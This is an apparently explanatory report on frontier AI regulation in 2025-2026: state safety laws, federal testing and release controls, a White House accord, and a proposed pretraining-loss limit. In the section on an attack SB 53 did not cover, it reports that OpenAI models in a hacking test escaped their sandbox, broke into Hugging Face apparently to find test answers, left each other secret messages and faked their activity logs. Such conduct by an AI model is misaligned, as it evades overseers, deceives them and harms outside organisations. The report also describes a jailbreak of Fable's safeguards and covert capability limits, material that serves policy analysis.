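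Under the law as signed, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, whether it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law doesn't require particular tests or set a standard for acceptable results.

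With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Both kinds of developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

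The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An earlier version covered contractors, but SB 53 as passed does not protect an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw.

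Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register a position on SB 53 with the committee. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not endorse the bill. According to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a Meta spokesperson said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and called the bill "a step in that direction". Several trade associations remained opposed, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which said they would accept the bill only with further changes.

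### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to match SB 53 more closely, which it did by March. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. One is New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

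Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

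OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. It described the three nearly identical laws as "reverse federalism", in which a few large states create a national standard in practice, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Why the second bill met less resistance

SB 53 was cheaper to comply with than SB 1047, carried less liability, did not restrict open releases and was closer to what companies already did. Because these changes came together, we can't tell from the two bills alone which mattered most. Later state laws and the differences between companies give some clues.

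The cost of audits was probably not decisive for OpenAI, since it opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the Illinois bill, and both required annual audits. The endorsement came before the public learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face, so public pressure over the attack can't explain it. However, a bad audit in Illinois would mainly show that a company had broken its own framework, while under SB 1047 it could have become evidence in a lawsuit over a disaster.

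Liability can cost a developer more than compliance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year that its model will cause $10 billion of damage that a court would hold it responsible for. The expected cost is $50 million a year, far more than an audit is likely to cost. Ordinary negligence law would expose the developer to part of this anyway, so SB 1047 would have added only the rest. SB 53 adds no liability, according to a press release from Senator Wiener's office. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills had shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

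Anthropic doesn't fit this explanation. In 2024 it asked Wiener to rely more on penalties after a catastrophe and less on enforcement beforehand. Its letter supporting SB 53 criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic seems to have objected more to the state telling it how to work than to having to pay for harm.

Meta's milder reaction to SB 53 makes sense if open weights were its main concern, because the new bill did not make developers responsible for modified copies. But open weights can't fully explain the opposition to SB 1047, since OpenAI and Google, whose leading models were closed, opposed it too.

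Anthropic argued in its letter that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. That made the bill easy to comply with, but much of SB 1047 also matched existing practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the veto, yet two of them still fought the bill because this overlap did not make up for its unfamiliar duties. Anthropic also supported SB 53 because, without it, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure work in order to compete. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a legal minimum solves this kind of commitment problem.

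The expert report made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53, but it only partly explains the bill's contents. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size and emphasised independent evaluation, but SB 53 gained a revenue threshold and lost its audits. The trade associations quoted the report when arguing against the bill. SB 53 also kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised in his veto message, and applied its main duties to even fewer companies. His stated reasons for the veto therefore don't explain why he signed the second bill.

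Fear of later rules, the F in the rule of thumb for opposition, probably mattered to the trade associations. They continued to object even after the maximum penalty fell to $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties. They wrote that a special whistleblower rule for one industry would set "a poor precedent". They also called the penalty excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. But lobbying for one more concession costs little for an association that already has lobbyists, so the objections don't prove that the associations expected much worse rules later. One late amendment reduced F by removing the attorney general's power to change who counted as a large developer and leaving any change to the legislature.

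OpenAI's record fits best with a fear of differing state laws. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with the federal government. SB 53 partly met this request by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules. OpenAI then endorsed a stricter law in Illinois when two others of its kind already existed. But Anthropic, which also preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, supported SB 53 without waiting for a federal law.

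The strongest evidence is that SB 1047's liability and prescriptive duties caused much of the opposition, although their importance varied between companies. The evidence can't separate the effect of SB 53's milder terms from the effect of a different political climate. In 2024 a veto was a real prospect, so opponents had a high chance of success. By September 2025 Newsom had a report from his own experts favouring transparency rules, and fighting SB 53 to the end would have been less likely to succeed.

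### What changed inside the companies

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its most visible effect was on the documents companies publish. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework alongside its older safety policy. Frameworks and reports on new models were already common, so the companies covered by the law had been doing much of what it requires, but they now face a penalty for ignoring their frameworks.

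Critics object that this holds companies only to their own promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is insufficient. The law penalises a developer for breaking a promise, but the developer can withdraw the promise without penalty if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. For example, a developer that has promised to pause development if a model passes a certain test of hacking ability can delete that commitment when it expects its next model to pass. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Competition is a more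 likely cause than SB 53, but the law did not prevent these changes.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, defends this flexibility. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A test that a legislature chose in 2025 might well have been too easy for the models of late 2026. But a law that lets companies choose their own tests is also unlikely to produce new ones. No developer seems to have said publicly that it added a test or changed how it trained a model because of SB 53.

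The rules on internal use are the most likely to have changed what developers do. Companies increasingly use their best models internally before releasing them. As the Carnegie Endowment explained soon after the law passed, the framework must cover extensive internal use and address the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months. A developer that had tested models only before public release would therefore have to start testing earlier. The summaries are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether any developer did so.

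Even legislators find it hard to judge compliance. Mission Local reported that at a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due by January 2027.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) regard producing evidence as the law's main purpose. The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues think it also needs to learn more about serious incidents and strengthen independent evaluation. They know the law well but aren't detached from it, because one of them co-led the expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the office that receives the incident reports.

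### Staying below the thresholds

A developer could avoid most of SB 53 by staying below either threshold. Compute is the easier of the two to adjust. With the formula used for the EU's threshold, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 55 trillion tokens takes 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below 10²⁶, and one trillion more tokens would bring the total just above it. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so the developer would need to leave room for them.

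A company still has an incentive to stay below the threshold after it has trained one model above it. That model makes it a frontier developer, but the law requires reports only on frontier models, so the company can avoid another report by keeping its next model smaller. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. More efficient training is a better explanation than avoidance, since Anthropic was used to writing such reports and would hardly build a worse model to escape one or a $1 million penalty.

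The revenue threshold is harder to avoid. It includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't escape it by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. A start-up just below $500 million could turn away customers, but few investors would approve. An AI developer that caps its revenue may be unable to pay for its next model, whereas French employers could stop hiring at 49 people and remain profitable. There is no evidence of bunching at either threshold, but so few companies are near them that bunching would be difficult to detect.

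A more immediate worry is that the thresholds miss capable developers that never tried to avoid them. The trade associations cited DeepSeek, whose V3 model was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute threshold. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updated definitions each year. These could take account of a model's abilities, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

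### An attack that SB 53 did not cover

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally prevent cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test.

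SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The July 2025 version also covered damage to "rights in money or property", but the legislature narrowed the definition to reduce industry opposition. Hugging Face could plausibly have shown such damage, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the earlier version.

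Another clause might have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it. Mission Local reported that investigators found OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but arguably not deception. The state evidently read the clause differently or didn't think the risk was high enough.

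Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the bill would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would have applied only if training the models had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 would also have required audits of OpenAI's safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. But neither reports nor audits would necessarily have revealed the flaw in the sandbox. Wiener was also running for Congress and had an interest in showing he had been right.

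In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by lacking proper safeguards and monitoring, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). SB 53 bans materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk, but older consumer law also covers misleading the public, so the suit is weak evidence that California has started to enforce SB 53.

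### OpenAI's request and the split over Massachusetts

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for better cybersecurity throughout development. No other major developer had previously called for changes to the law.

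The attack clearly prompted OpenAI's request, but the request fits three possible motives. The company's engineers may have concluded that the risk was greater than they had thought. The company had already disclosed its own incident, so a reporting duty would mainly require more disclosure from its competitors. It also faced an investigation and calls for much stronger measures, and may have hoped a mild rule would hold them off (a negative F in the rule of thumb).

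A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

OpenAI had accepted annual audits in Illinois only months earlier. Those auditors check whether a company followed its own framework. The Massachusetts evaluators would come three times as often and assess the risk itself, so they could conclude that the framework is inadequate. This would take away some of the control over standards that SB 53 leaves with developers. It could also affect engineering more directly, because companies would need to have their models and test environments ready for outsiders on a fixed schedule. The split among the three companies doesn't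 show whether frequency, cost or loss of control mattered most. But all three would face broadly the same duties, so differences in strategy or in their views of AI risk probably explain more of the split than the cost of the tests does.

### Newsom returns to shutdowns and audits

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that brought back much of what he had vetoed. They include baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

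Companies that opposed SB 53 because it would set a precedent could say that stricter rules did follow, in Illinois within a year and perhaps soon in California. Illinois used SB 53 as its template and added audits before the attack became public, which is some evidence that the first law made the next one easier to pass. Newsom's recommendations are much weaker evidence. They came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests, and California might have demanded shutdown powers after those incidents even without SB 53.

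## US federal testing and release controls in 2026

In June 2026, five months before Newsom asked for the power to shut down dangerous models, the federal government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. Two weeks later, it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a model. No act of Congress requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and President Trump expressly stated in an executive order signed at the start of June that the order did not authorise such a requirement.

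The federal government's first rule for frontier models was much lighter. Under *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, a company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the weights, and share the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

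Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. There is no good evidence that it changed any technical choice. According to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the order would not have covered them.

### Voluntary testing and the June order

The government also tested models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a testing centre in the Commerce Department access to new models. The centre continued under Trump with a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

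Pressure for stronger federal controls grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, President Trump pulled a draft executive order hours before its signing, over concerns that it could slow American companies in competing with China.

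Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, directing officials to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

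Because the test is classified, a developer doesn't know what score triggers designation and can't aim just below it, as it could with a compute threshold. The test covers only cyber ability, so a developer could in principle avoid designation by making its model worse at hacking, for example by removing some security material from the training data. The order does not specify whether officials should test a model with its safeguards on. If they test it with safeguards off, better filters would make the model safer to release but would not change its designation.

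The 30 days of government testing are a small burden if they overlap with the developer's own tests, and a larger one if the model is otherwise ready for release and rivals are close behind.

### Ten days later

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, a government directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

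The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

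Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government has not published evidence against it. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern. It also argued, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

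The law also fit hosted models poorly. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers, not its weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that future answers don't exist yet, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. Anthropic complied, and the department withdrew the controls on 30 June, so the courts never settled the matter.

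### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public, after two White House offices asked it to limit the release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

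CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies make the decisions about releases.

OpenAI had good reason to accept a request that it could legally have refused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-week preview would cost it $50 million and a forced withdrawal $300 million. OpenAI should then accept if it thinks refusing carries more than a one-in-six chance of a forced withdrawal. After what had happened to Anthropic, few companies would have felt safe assuming a lower chance. For every other developer, the withdrawal of Fable raised L in the rule of thumb for opposition. Techopedia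 relays a report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval, which would make the threat fairly direct.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that it does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner set out the reasoning earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government now sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets them early and affects when companies release them. No single step creates a licence, but Conner thinks the steps together do, because the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to any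 company that declines to take part.

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the supposedly voluntary programme was in fact involuntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold.

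Under the order's own terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this doesn't limit powers that the government already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those to require a licence to export Anthropic's models. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

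The argument that these controls amount to licensing is weaker for the system as a whole. An ordinary licensing law gives developers criteria to meet and usually a way to appeal, and it makes release without a licence illegal. None of this is known to apply to a company that refuses to share its model. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit that no statute authorizes. The government can still achieve much of what a licence would, as long as companies expect refusing to hurt them more than a short delay would.

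Secrecy makes the system hard to assess. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner notes that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point affects safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also criticises the secrecy.

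Conner wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Three major proposals (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) would give a federal regulator power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ mainly in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and intervene when they detect possible misuse. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5%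 of sessions.

Mythos 5 lacks the cyber classifiers. Anthropic offered it to the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, the programme it had created for Mythos Preview. It also planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. This design lets a company sell one trained model to customers it trusts to different degrees, without removing dangerous knowledge from the model.

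The government did not cause this choice. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, two months before the order, and had said it would release such abilities widely only once its safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic's approach may have influenced the order, since the order's "trusted partners" closely resemble the partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic did consult the government, though, about who should get Mythos 5.

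Having two versions affected how the withdrawal ended. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable four days later. Mythos came back first because Anthropic knew who was using it. A company with only one version and no vetted customers could not have restored access in stages.

### What changed before Fable returned

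The government's action led Anthropic to train a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Nobody has reported any change to the underlying model.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose 100,000 programming requests include 100 harmful ones. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. If the company tightened the filter so that it caught 99% but wrongly flagged 3%, it would flag nine more harmful requests and about 2,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic hasn't published the actual rates. A flagged user still gets an answer from Opus.

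A developer has a reason to accept this bad trade-off if a single embarrassing jailbreak could get its model withdrawn. Anthropic was already deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a wide safety margin. Anthropic says the technique from Amazon only unlocked requests within that margin, not anything dangerous. If this is right, the government made Anthropic block routine defensive work more thoroughly, with little benefit to security.

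As part of its response, Anthropic was drafting a proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging jailbreaks more consistently. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same things. Anthropic therefore stands to benefit from this standard, but a shared scale would also make it harder for officials to act arbitrarily.

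The following table separates the government's influence from other causes.

| Change | Date in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected partners | April | Its own policy |
| Anthropic releases one model in two versions | 9 June | Its own policy |
| Anthropic drops hidden limits on using Fable for AI research | 10 June | Complaints from users |
| Anthropic adds a classifier for the reported technique | 12–30 June | The government's directive |
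| OpenAI strengthens the safeguards on GPT-5.6 | Before 26 June | Mostly its own policy |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | 26 June | The government's request |

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" before the change on 10 June. The company reversed its policy within about a day of the launch, so customers can evidently get a safeguard changed at least as quickly as a government can.

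OpenAI's reasons are harder to separate. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* cites uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. Altman's statement is better evidence about the first release, because it describes what the company would otherwise have done and agrees with the news reports. The safeguards seem more like OpenAI's own initiative. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, which would have been difficult to arrange in the two weeks after the action against Anthropic.

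The directive could have later effects because it gave every developer a reason to collect more information about its users. Anthropic might have kept Fable running for Americans if it had been able to identify them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Before the directive, Anthropic had already announced and begun a policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

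### The September accord

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

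The accord is voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding. But on 3 December the companies and the chairs of the president's AI task force agreed on dates for its main goals. The companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that board reviews are due in January.

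The order of the deadlines is a weakness because auditors will start work a month before the standards are due. At first, they may have little to check companies against except the companies' own rules. Companies also have only four weeks to choose an auditor, which favours organisations they already know.

Meta signed the accord although it had refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice. The accord imposes no fines and doesn't cover copyright, so it carries less of the legal risk that Meta objected to in Europe. Companies may also hope that it will hold off stricter laws, but the White House is considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

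### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already gone further. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations work within agreed limits and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

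Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and the company could end its access. Embedded evaluators can still see things that a test before release would miss, such as how a company uses unreleased models. Their presence could encourage developers to test models earlier and keep better records of their behaviour.

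It is too early to tell whether that has happened, or how much the government influenced these agreements. Anthropic made its announcement 16 days after it signed the accord. But both companies had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave them a strong reason to invite outsiders in even without the accord.

### Acceptance and resistance

Neither company that the government restrained in June opposed government testing in principle. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that the June directive did not meet this standard. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for their tests. OpenAI accepted the limited preview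 as the fastest way to a general release but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Investors had tried to stop or soften the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, was a leading opponent. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) credits the industry with a "minor win", because the final order cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. It adds that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory (F in the rule of thumb for opposition).

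Events soon seemed to justify that fear, but they don't show that the mild order led to the harsh action, because the Commerce Department used powers it would have had without the order. The order may have made officials more willing to intervene, or alarm about Mythos may have caused both the order and the action.

Some companies decided that clear rules would have been better than none. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, described the new approach as "opaque, almost vibes-based". The James Madison Institute objects to any vetting before release, because a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. That concern is more serious when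 officials have a grudge against the company. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so it was harder to believe that security was the only reason for the directive.

Few start-ups train models powerful enough for the government to test. Many build products on other companies' models, and those that relied on Fable lost it on a Friday evening without notice. This gives them a reason to design products that can switch between models, as the therapy company Limbic already does. The preview of GPT-5.6 was limited to a group of about 20, so start-ups outside it might have had to compete with companies that had the better model.

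Most of the measures that resolved the June dispute wouldn't work for open-weight developers. Anthropic could switch Fable off, add a classifier and bring it back because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. A government that worries about an open model has to act before release, so a vetting system poses a greater risk to open-weight developers than to those that keep their models private. Restricting American models may also achieve little by itself, since Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable.

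### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long accused leading AI companies of supporting regulation because it burdens their rivals. In October 2025 Sacks said that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and that it was to blame for state rules that were harming start-ups. A large company could gain from a rule even though it also has to pay to comply, because the cost is a smaller share of its revenue. If tests and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, and a company with revenue of $50 million spends 20%.

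Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. In June 2026 Anthropic again asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

The reply about customers is only partly convincing, because a rule could help start-ups that build apps on Claude while hurting rivals that train competing models. The exemption is a better answer, since a company that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to support a law that exempts most of them. Anthropic also kept asking for a legal power to block unsafe models after the government had blocked Anthropic's own. But a predictable process would suit the company better than another sudden directive, so these continued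 requests don't prove that its motives were unselfish.

The charge is more convincing when applied to who writes the details. Anthropic is drafting the scale for jailbreaks with some of the largest technology companies, and has offered the government its own evaluations and tools to use on other developers. Six very large companies agreed to the accord. If the White House makes it binding, smaller companies could have to follow standards that suit their competitors' existing methods. The federal framework may also lack the protection that Amodei cited in California's law. The June order tells officials to designate models by their cyber ability and doesn't mention company size, so a start-up with an exceptionally capable model could face the same review as Anthropic.

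## The proposal to limit models by pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree to limit how far they pretrain models until they understand them better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that such a limit could push research toward reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

The proposal differs from a small regulatory requirement because it is voluntary, would halt a line of development at a certain point, and is openly intended to slow AI down. But it led people who would have to work under a limit to argue in public, using their own companies' data, about how the choice of measure would redirect their work.

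### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

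L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Perplexity is e^L, so loss is also called log-perplexity. Suppose the test has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 60%, 40% and 90% would have a loss of 0.51.

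OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732. The models' geometric average probability for the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 48% with the unreleased model.

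*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured loss, and the company admits that its test sample is small.

### Pachocki's common limits

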